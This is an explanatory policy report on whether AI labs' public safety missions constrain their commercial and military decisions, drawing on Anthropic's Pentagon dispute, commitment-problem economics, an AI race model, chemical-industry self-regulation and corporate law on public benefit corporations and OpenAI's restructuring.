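# Whether public safety missions constrain AI labs' commercial and military decisions

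## What the labs promise and what would count as a constraint

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models (the "labs") say publicly that they exist to make advanced AI safe or to make it benefit humanity. They also sell those models to businesses, governments and armed forces, and they need very large sums of money to keep up with one another. Sooner or later, a customer offers one of these labs a contract on terms it dislikes, and the lab can sign, bargain or walk away. The question is whether its stated mission affects which it chooses.

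In February 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, meaning that the government could use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked for the department. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive publicly refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the dispute was still in the courts in late October.

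A company with no mission might also refuse such a contract because it feared lawsuits or did not trust its own product, so the refusal alone does not prove that the mission mattered.

### The wording of the missions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its 2018 Charter states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". The safety commitments are in the Charter's principles, where OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

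The mission sentence has hardly changed since 2018. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats it in *Our principles* (2026) and follows it with five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety, which had its own heading in 2018, now comes up under empowerment, as a duty to minimise harm, and under resilience. Altman does not repeat the promise to assist a rival, although he expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

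OpenAI's tax filings show a sharper break. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares them year by year. In the 2022 and 2023 filings, the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing omits both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, takes it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The change is weak evidence for that, because the shorter sentence is essentially the one in the 2018 Charter. Ebrahim also argues, more convincingly, that it will be hard to hold a board accountable for safety when its mission does not mention it. For commercial decisions, dropping the clause about financial return may matter more than dropping "safely".

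Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed the industry was not taking safety seriously enough, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, quotes the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind has a similar mission, given on its web page *Finding humour in AI* as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

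The remaining two companies have other aims. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. Neither its stated mission nor its parent company's mentions safety. SpaceXAI's mission is to "build AI tools that assist researchers in solving complex challenges", according to its *Understand the Universe*. SpaceX's mission is to make life multiplanetary, "understand the true nature of the universe" and carry consciousness to the stars, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

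Meta has changed what it means by safety. Its earlier statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, contained a conventional warning that AI beyond human ability would "raise novel safety concerns", and promised care over which models to release openly. By August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was proposing "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence is safest when everybody has it, and that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. On this view, delaying a release is itself a risk, so even a sincere commitment to safety would seldom be a reason to hold a product back.

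Anthropic and Google DeepMind stress safety most, followed by OpenAI, because of its Charter, then Meta, and finally xAI. But the differences in wording are small. None of the five current mission sentences contains the word "safe"; the nearest are "responsible" and "responsibly". Narrower promises are easier to check than a promise to benefit humanity, which a company can reconcile with almost any sale. Experts who spoke to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's governance, that it gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

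### Five kinds of promise

AI labs make at least five kinds of safety commitments, and a lab can keep one kind while dropping another.

| Kind of promise | What it covers | Who can change it, and how easily |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | What the company exists to achieve | Directors and shareholders, by formal vote, if the sentence stands in the corporate charter; management, at will, if it stands only on a website |
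| Public commitment | One specific promise about conduct, which outsiders can in principle check | Management, at the price of some embarrassment |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with the models | Management, at short notice; it can also grant a chosen customer an exception |
| Safety framework | Which safeguards a model needs once it has a given dangerous capability | Management, at some companies with the board's approval |
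| Contract term | What one particular customer may do | Ordinarily neither side alone, while the contract runs |

OpenAI's mission has the most elaborate protections against change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the for-profit company to get written approval from its nonprofit parent before amending the article that states the mission. The parent must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. This requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but it prevents OpenAI from changing the article without the attorney general knowing beforehand.

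Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Delaware law ordinarily requires the board and then the shareholders to approve any amendment to its certificate of incorporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. How far these documents legally bind the directors is a separate question.

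Promises outside the corporate charter are much easier to revise, and the labs are fairly open about this. Altman lists adaptability among OpenAI's principles and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" they change. He is promising to announce revisions, which is useful, but not to avoid them. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, can be somewhat harder to change where directors have a say. Meta, for instance, is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

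A contract term is the firmest of the five kinds while it lasts, because it binds the customer as well as the lab. But the public seldom gets to read these terms, and their effect can depend heavily on their wording. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what a phrase like "illegal surveillance of Americans" covers.

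Anthropic's two exceptions belonged to more than one of these kinds. According to Amodei, the company's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses. Anthropic had also publicly announced them as red lines, meaning uses a company says it will not permit whatever the customer offers. Accepting an "any lawful use" term would have removed the contractual limit and broken the public commitment without changing the mission's wording.

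### When a promise constrains a decision

A mission or a commitment constrains a decision if the company would have chosen otherwise without it, given the same customers, rivals, technology and laws. If the decision would have been the same, the promise was not a constraint, however sincerely people at the company believe in it.

Nobody can run that experiment. The closest substitute is a case in which labs with different missions face the same demand, though the labs will also differ in other ways, such as how badly they need the money. Without such a case, three tests help in judging the decision itself.

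One requirement is that the company gave up something of value, such as revenue, a release date or a customer's goodwill. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test" comes if and when the question of public benefit "becomes costly". A promise that has never been triggered is therefore weak evidence of a constraint. OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival is striking, but its typical trigger is that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and would presumably judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough.

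Another test is whether the mission explains the decision better than the other obvious motives, which are reputation, recruitment, legal risk and doubts about whether the product works. The test gives different results for Amodei's two exceptions. His main argument against fully autonomous weapons is that today's models "are simply not reliable enough", and he allows that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. A company with no safety mission could reason the same way. He argues that using AI for domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, which is much closer to an argument from mission.

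A lab's need to recruit and keep staff is hard to separate from its mission as an explanation for refusing a contract. If engineers joined because of the mission and would leave if the lab signed, then a refusal meant to keep them depends indirectly on the mission. It seems fair to count this as a constraint, though a fragile one, since it lasts only as long as the staff care about the mission and can find work elsewhere.

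Companies' statements about their own motives are of limited use because companies adjust them to the audience. A lab has reason to stress sacrifice to recruits and the public, and to play it down to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The last test is whether a restraint survives pressure, such as a threatened penalty, a rival that takes the deal, or a cheaper product without the same limits. Kreps wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as they compete with open Chinese models that answer more freely. If a company reverses a refusal a few months later, its promise did little more than delay the decision.

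Amodei writes that Anthropic earlier gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On the company's own figure, that decision easily passes the test of cost, but it is harder to tell whether it passes the test of motive, because the company had reasons besides its mission. The Pentagon had designated some of the firms as Chinese military companies, so serving them carried legal and political risk. Anthropic also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep a good product from competitors. Amodei says the decision went against the company's *short-term* interest, which leaves open whether it served the company's long-term interest.

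The tests also miss some constraints. A mission may influence a company early, when it decides not to build a product or bid for a contract, and outsiders will rarely hear of those decisions. Public refusals are easier to find, and companies have strong reasons to advertise them.

### Why a mission can favour the deal

People at the labs give three reasons why commercial and military work may serve a safety mission rather than conflict with it.

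Research on the most capable models, including safety research, takes computing power that only a large business or a very generous donor can pay for. OpenAI anticipated in its Charter that it would need "substantial resources", and its *Built to benefit everyone* describes a structure in which "mission and commercial success advance together".

Influence is another reason for a lab to stay at the frontier. OpenAI argued in 2018 that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A leading lab can set an example and has access to legislators and generals. If it falls behind, it loses that standing, and its scruples then affect only its own shrinking share of the market.

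The third reason, which applies to military work in particular, is that if the worst outcomes include an autocracy with the strongest AI, then arming democracies is itself a safety goal. Amodei holds that defending America and its fellow democracies with AI is of "existential importance". According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that it was committed to working with free societies against the danger of AI-equipped surveillance states. Zuckerberg reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, holding that the United States falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any specific issue in the technology's development.

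These arguments are serious, so selling to an army does not in itself breach any of the five missions. They are also dangerously convenient, because if they always held, no contract could ever conflict with a mission. Each depends on facts that a lab could get wrong or neglect to check: that the revenue does reach safety research, that the lab uses its influence once it has it, and that the democratic customer stays within democratic limits. OpenAI's Charter also contains a counter-argument, the concern that the last stage of AGI development will become a race with no time for precautions. Every lab that insists on being at the frontier adds to that race. Kreps doubts that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" would even ask the right questions about public benefit.

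The informative cases are those in which a customer wants a particular term or use that the lab's own account of its mission rules out. A safety lab's work with the military does not by itself make a case informative.

### How models reach customers

Whether a lab can enforce a promise about how customers use its models depends partly on how it sells them. In a direct sale, the customer sends requests to computers that the lab runs or rents, so the lab can log the requests, filter them and close the account. The lab's safety stack consists of filters, monitoring and the training that makes a model refuse some requests.

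Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which offers models from several labs, instead of directly from a lab. The lab's rules still apply, but the provider deals with the customer and may hold the usage records, so the lab may depend on the provider to notice a breach.

Use on classified networks is even harder to check, because outsiders have no access to them. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir and cleared for data up to the "secret" level. By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. Scientific American reports that an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology.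 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or anything beyond routine technical matters with its partners. If the executive did ask, Anthropic evidently could not check for itself whether Claude had been used.

On such a network, the lab can still rely on the model's training, the terms of the contract and its power to withhold the next version. It may have no way to tell whether Claude is summarising intelligence reports or helping to pick targets. This also affects the test of cost, because a customer gives up very little by accepting a restriction that nobody can check.

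A lab has the least control over a model that customers can download and run on their own machines. Meta plans to resume releasing some models openly, and it promises that its hosted assistants will have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what the user does. Meta can still publish a usage policy for both, but it would have to learn of any breach from someone else.

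## Why a promise might or might not bind a company: the theory

A lab that can see how a customer uses its model and can cut the customer off must also be willing to do so. Even if it forbade a use in good faith, it may later find a buyer for that use and have more to gain by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Economists call this the commitment problem.

### Why sincere promises go bad

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government's best plan can later stop being the best one even if the government's aims stay the same, a problem usually called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build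 them, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

Patents have the same structure and are closer to an AI lab's position. Inventors invest because they expect a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it, so a government that looked only forward would cancel the patent and would then get fewer inventions.

In Kydland and Prescott's algebra, a government does no harm by considering only the future if people's earlier choices did not depend on what they expected it to do, or if those choices did not affect its goals. Neither condition is likely to hold for a lab. Researchers join it, customers sign up and legislators hold off on regulating it partly because they believe its promises. By the time the lab has to keep a promise, it has already received much of that benefit, and a manager who asks only what is best from now on will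 ignore it.

One remedy is to set a penalty in advance for breaking the promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

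Companies rarely make bets like that. They usually stake their reputation, which Schelling points out works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. Secrecy about either removes the penalty, which seriously weakens promises about classified work. Ambiguity also weakens a promise. A negotiator who has decided to concede needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the old commitment, and the other side benefits from helping to find one. A lab and a government department that both want a deal therefore share an interest in vague wording. Schelling also notes that someone who fears a penalty can proceed by small steps, none of them dramatic enough to trigger it.

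Some commitments depend on other people to enforce them. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, until the officials cannot accept a low offer even if they want to. A lab that recruits engineers by pointing to its red lines puts itself in a similar position, whether or not it means to.

Cheap talk is a statement that a company can make or abandon without penalty, so it does not show whether the company means it. A mission statement about benefiting humanity is close to cheap talk. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defined a costly signal in a 2023 brief as a statement or action that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backed down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying one's hands, which means making a commitment that carries a penalty only if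 broken, from sinking costs, which means spending resources up front. A published red line ties a lab's hands. Money spent on safety research is a sunk cost, which suggests that the lab cared when it spent the money but does little to stop it changing its mind.

Even a costly signal can lose credibility over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to companies. In a "power shift", the stakes grow so much that a penalty that once looked large becomes trivial. In a "type shift", different people take over the decision, or the same people come to want different things. A lab that grows quickly and changes its leadership is exposed to both.

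### When dropping a restriction pays

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. A lab will drop a restriction when

V > pR + E + M

where V is what it gains by dropping the restriction, p is the chance that outsiders notice, R is the loss of trust, staff and customers if they do, E is the expected legal penalty, and M is the weight that the lab's leaders put on the mission itself, expressed in money. The table works through some cases. All the numbers are illustrative and can be read as millions of dollars, with R fixed at 100.

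| Case | V | pR | E | M | Total cost of dropping | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal penalty, p = 0.9 | 200 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 140 | Goes |
| Legal penalty added | 200 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 220 | Stays |
| Legal penalty, but leaders indifferent to the mission | 200 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 170 | Goes |
| Legal penalty, and the buyer threatens a loss of 50 | 250 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 220 | Goes |
| Legal penalty, but secret work, p = 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 140 | Goes |

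The restriction survives in only one row, and there it needs both the legal penalty and the leaders' commitment to the mission, because neither is large enough alone to hold the lab. This matters for the definition of a constraint. With the legal penalty in place, the mission changes the decision only if V is between 170 and 220. Below that range, the lab would refuse even if its leaders cared nothing for the mission, and above it the lab would accept however sincere they were, so small and very large contracts are both poor tests of M.

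A threat adds to V because agreeing also spares the lab the punishment. In the example the lab has only 20 to spare, so any threatened loss above 20 is enough to make it agree if it is sure the buyer will carry out the threat. If the lab thinks this only half likely, the loss has to exceed 40. The buyer has a commitment problem too, since punishing a supplier may mean losing the best product on the market. Schelling advises the threatened party to commit itself visibly before the threat arrives, so that the threat can no longer change its decision. The danger is that both sides commit themselves and neither can back down. Governments do sometimes carry out their threats. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the court fight over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier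 on national-security grounds.

### Telling reputation from conviction

When a lab turns down V to keep a promise, outsiders learn that the right-hand side of the inequality was at least as large as V, but not how much each term contributed. For example, two labs might face no legal penalty, with R at 100 and M at 50 for the first, and R at 150 and M at 5 for the second. If the chance of being noticed is 0.9, both labs will drop a restriction for anything over 140, so they will give the same answer to every offer, and their press releases will probably be similar too.

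The two labs behave differently when p is low. At a 0.1 chance of being noticed, the lab with the stronger convictions accepts only offers above 60, while the other accepts anything over 20, so only the second would take an offer worth 40. The best evidence about M is therefore a decision that a lab expected to stay secret but that later came out through a lawsuit, a leak or an official inquiry. Such evidence is scarce, and it is probably skewed, because people leak discreditable decisions more readily than honourable ones.

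If customers, staff and the public all turn against a restriction, perhaps in wartime, keeping it earns the lab no goodwill, so a lab that keeps it anyway gives better evidence of conviction. If a restriction disappears soon after a change of chief executive, while the staff, the customers and the law stay the same, the previous chief executive's convictions probably kept it in place.

Employees who would leave if the lab betrayed its mission count towards R, not M, so a mission can constrain even a lab whose leaders are quite cynical.

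### The argument that someone worse will sell

People inside a lab may accept everything above and still think that refusing is a mistake. Their reasoning, which can be called the replacement argument, runs as follows:

1. If we refuse, the customer will buy from a rival.
2. The rival's product will serve the customer's purpose about as well as ours.
3. The rival will take less care than we would, so more harm will follow.
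4. Our refusal will have no other good effects large enough to outweigh that harm.
5. We should do whatever leads to the least harm, so we should sell.

Anthropic made a similar argument, that competitors would carry on regardless, when it dropped its pledge to pause development. This argument can lower M in the inequality without the leaders becoming any less sincere, because a mission gives them a reason to refuse only to the extent that refusing prevents something. If they think there is an 80% chance that a rival will supply the same thing, an M of 50 falls to 10. The total in the table's one surviving case then falls from 220 to 180, and the company drops the restriction. If they also think the rival would do more harm, M turns negative and the mission becomes a reason to sign.

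The claim that a rival's product will do just as well is empirical and often doubtful. If the rival's model is weaker, or takes a year to install on secure networks, a refusal puts the customer at a disadvantage and may lead it to resume negotiations. Whether a weaker model is also safer depends on its use. Surveillance becomes more harmful as the model gets better at it, so a customer left with a poor model does less damage. With a weapon that picks its own targets, much of the danger comes from mistakes, so a worse model may kill more of the wrong people.

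A lab's claim that it would take more care than a rival is weakest in the cases that matter, because the customer is often asking the lab to give up the safeguard that made it more careful. A lab that agrees may still have better-trained models or more attentive engineers than its rival, but it has to show that these make up for the restriction it gave up.

One company's refusal can also make it easier for others to refuse. Employees at other labs may ask for the same terms, and legislators may notice a gap in the law. If a norm forms, the customer may find no rival willing to sell. But if the company suffers badly for refusing, the others learn to comply.

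The argument also excuses far too many sellers. Every lab except the least careful can truthfully point to a less careful one, and the least careful lab is unlikely to want an excuse. Each lab also judges its own carefulness when a large contract depends on the answer. The argument could still be sound in a particular case, but a lab relying on it should give some evidence about whether the actual rival was willing to sell, how good its product was, and what terms it accepted.

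### What the race model assumes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models something slightly different from the replacement argument, though readers sometimes take it as mathematical support for that argument. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

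Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. Lowering safety also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting safety when the expected gain equals the added risk, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams that merely dislike each other (e = 0.5), the risk disappears.

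With the same numbers, the average risk of disaster rises from a half to two thirds when the two hostile teams can see each other's capability. The leader then only has to move fast enough to stay ahead, so its level of safety depends on the size of its lead.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that precautions always slow developers down, and that there are no customers and no regulator. A participant in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers have some incentive to be safe, because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world, and suggested adding a regulator. The single-winner assumption fits sales to businesses and armies badly, since several labs can sell to the same customer year after year.

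The most important point for the replacement argument is that no team in the model is inherently more careless than the others. All the teams draw their capability from the same range and feel the same enmity, and they cut corners because of their situation. The model therefore supports the view that competition can make equally well-meaning labs less careful, but it doesn't support a particular lab's belief that it is better than the others. If anything, it suggests that such beliefs are dangerous, because a team convinced that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe has a high e, and high enmity drives safety down.

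### What happened when the chemical industry promised to behave

Older industries have made voluntary promises for long enough to produce data on them. The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The association required every member to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

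The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide how much pollution to cut. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme changed anything. They used the emissions that factories must report to the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any year after the programme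 began.

The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about saying that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

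Later work on pollution reached a harsher conclusion. In an early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that firms chose whether to join, which could have biased the earlier result in either direction. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they corrected for this, partly by using conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. King and Lenox had suggested that membership could have this effect by acting as a kind of insurance against criticism, because a firm that feels less pressure can relax.

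The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that taking part prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The size of the effect is uncertain. A different statistical method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, and members' plants had more accidents than other plants when the comparison did not adjust for which firms joined.

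Still, the contrast has a plausible explanation. In their slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident costs the firm money in liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Cutting pollution takes new equipment and mostly benefits other people. If this explanation is right, the programme helped firms do what was already in their financial interest but failed when keeping the promise required a sacrifice.

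Two studies found no clear effect from the outside checks that the programme later added. By 2002 an official of the programme had answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a reformed management system and third-party verification of a new security programme, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 all members had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

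King and Lenox proposed a stronger remedy than certification, which was to have informed outsiders impose penalties. Their model was the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they hardly competed with one another, and a federal regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

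### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Nash observes that trade associations impose codes in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe, and AI arguably qualifies. The labs' safety frameworks also resemble the chemical industry's codes, since each company largely sets its own thresholds and reports on itself. If the pattern holds, labs can be expected to keep promises that protect them from their own accidents, such as guarding against the theft of a model, better than promises that protect other people from a paying customer. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons that might malfunction would then be easier to sustain than its other exception, for surveillance.

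The comparison with Responsible Care is unfair to the AI labs in one respect, because a lab that breaks its word should bear more of the damage itself. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members sharing one reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) stresses that the industry as a whole often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives individual firms a reason to make less effort. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, each has made promises in its own name, and journalists follow all of them closely.

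In another respect the comparison is too favorable to the labs. King and Lenox could show that the chemical firms fell short only because the law required factories to report their emissions of each chemical. Nobody keeps a comparable inventory of what customers do with AI models. In nuclear power, the government also backed the industry's promises and punished companies that broke them, which raised E. When the Pentagon is the customer, the government may instead ask the lab to drop the restriction, and it can raise V with both a contract and a threat.

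## What company charters and court rulings oblige the labs to do

An AI lab can be legally penalized for breaking a promise only if a law or agreement makes the promise a duty and someone has the right to enforce it. Such duties can come from company law, agreements with state officials and new AI statutes. Most of these rules set who decides and what they may consider, but leave the decision itself to the company.

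### The duty to balance

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors run the company for its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so a board can usually turn down a defence contract by arguing that it would hurt the company's reputation. A board takes a greater risk by saying openly that profit is not the aim. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted to preserve its culture of community service after their deaths. The judge would not accept a policy that openly sought not to maximise a for-profit company's value for its shareholders.

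Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. xAI had a similar status in Nevada but dropped it in 2024. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are ordinary corporations.

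Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. It treats a director's decision as proper if the director was informed, had no personal stake in the matter and made a choice that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Almost any considered answer to a customer would meet that standard. A board could accept the Pentagon's terms because the money pays for safety research, or reject them because surveillance harms the public, and a court would probably uphold either decision.

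Members of the public cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty merely because they would gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 reduced the stake its shareholders need to sue over its mission. Before the listing, they needed 2% of the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so that stake would cost $30 billion. Now a few investors can sue if they hold $2 million of shares between them. They would still have to show that the directors were careless or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made the same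 choice.

The public benefit corporation form therefore does more to protect a board that wants to put safety first than to restrain one that doesn't. It has also been easier to abandon since Delaware amended its law in 2020 to require only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes, unless a company's own documents require more.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Under OpenAI's earlier structure, a nonprofit controlled the commercial company from 2019, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

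Pressure from Microsoft and employees reversed the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman without a court ruling. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put in doubt. The board had the right to choose the chief executive, but most of the company's value lay in people who could move to Microsoft within weeks.

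The New York Times reported that Helen Toner, a director, told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the mission but a weak threat, as Schelling's work would predict, because carrying it out would have destroyed most of what the board was there to govern. The board eventually gave in.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal, so the episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which makes trust and safety hard to separate completely. Still, the board was not trying to block a release or a contract. It also never gave the staff a detailed reason to accept such a loss, and it might have kept more of them on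 its side if it had published evidence of a specific danger.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have sued to stop it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After long negotiations, the two officials let a different restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments.

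The nonprofit still lost a lot in the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had fought the original plan, compares the old, proposed and final structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Under the old structure, the mission took priority in every decision, profits above a cap went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have decided never to sell it. The final structure dropped the profit cap and the special treatment of AGI, and kept the mission's priority only for safety and security.

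In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that the prospect of more shares gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

OpenAI's remaining obligation is still stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the mission with shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not those financial interests. An OpenAI director who wants to hold back a dangerous model must therefore ignore the lost revenue, whereas an Anthropic director must weigh it, at least in principle.

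Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend the commercial board's meetings and see its papers. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a California court would settle any dispute about it.

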